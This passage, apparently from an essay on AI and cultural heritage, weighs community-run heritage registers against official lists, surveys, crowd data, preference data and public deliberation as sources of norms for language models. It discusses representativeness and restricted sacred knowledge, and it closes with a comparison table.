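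Communities can collect data for AI and keep control of it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the data. But the project concerned language, so it doesn't show that a model would give better advice if it used a community's own heritage register.

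### Who speaks for the community?

The people who write a register may be unrepresentative in much the same way as those who apply to an official list. A community organisation may not represent the whole community. The guild that applied for the Dutch Sinterklaas entry was a community organisation, and so are many councils of male elders. An open wiki lets critics add their views, but a young widow who depends on her in-laws may not dare to, even if she knows how.

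Communities can reduce this danger without returning the decision to the state. A register could name the people behind each entry, let members add a dissenting version, and collect anonymous comments from people whom a rule would disadvantage. If two neighbourhoods perform a ritual differently, the register could include an entry for each.

Some groups, such as Danish people who celebrate Christmas, have no obvious body to consult. An Indigenous nation may have a council with a mandate from its members, although some members may dispute that mandate. For groups without such a body, a survey is probably a better source than any organisation that claims to represent them.

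### Knowledge that is not meant to be public

Community control also means that some knowledge never reaches a developer. In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men won a court order stopping the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford in Australia's Northern Territory. The book contained religious secrets that their elders had shared with him in confidence decades earlier, and that women, children and uninitiated men were not supposed to see.

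The 2003 Convention allows for such limits. Under Article 13, states should ensure access to heritage while "respecting customary practices governing access" to parts of it. A librarian can keep a book behind a desk and ask who wants it, but a language model that has learned its contents can't reliably restrict access this way, because it can't verify whether the user is an initiated man or a child.

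Secret material therefore shouldn't go into training data. A community could keep it in a separate database with its own access rules, or leave it offline. In its public entry, the community could state only that some parts of a ceremony are restricted and whom to ask. The developer could then instruct the chatbot not to guess at the rest. This makes the register less complete, but users who learn that a subject is restricted still learn something true about the community's values.

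### The six questions side by side

None of these sources does better than an official list on every question. Surveys are best at showing how opinion divides, crowd questions at everyday manners, and deliberation at producing rules that a model can follow. Community registers have the strongest claim to authority when members can safely disagree. Much depends on how people run each one, so the table describes typical cases:

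| Source | Who has authority? | Does it state norms? | Whom does it cover? | How current is it? | Does it record dissent? | How do mistakes get corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official heritage lists | States, with community consent | Rarely | Practices that states nominate | Often years old | Rarely | The state or UNESCO amends the entry |
| Opinion surveys | Researchers | Opinions about norms | Whole countries, but small groups poorly | A new round every few years | Yes, as percentages | Later surveys |
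| Crowd questions | Participants and the researchers who filter them | Often, as everyday manners | Whoever signs up | Fixed when collection ends | Rarely | Researchers revise the set |
| Preference data | Developers, who choose the prompts and answers | Only through people's choices | Paid participants in a few countries | Fixed when collection ends | Yes, if several people judge the same answers | New comparisons and retraining |
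| Public deliberation | The organiser, unless participants have binding power | Yes, as rules for the model | Usually about a thousand people or fewer | As recent as the last review | Yes, if minority versions stay in the text | The next review |
| Community registers | The community, or those who speak for it | If the community wants to | One community at a time | Potentially very | If critics can safely contribute | Members edit the entry |
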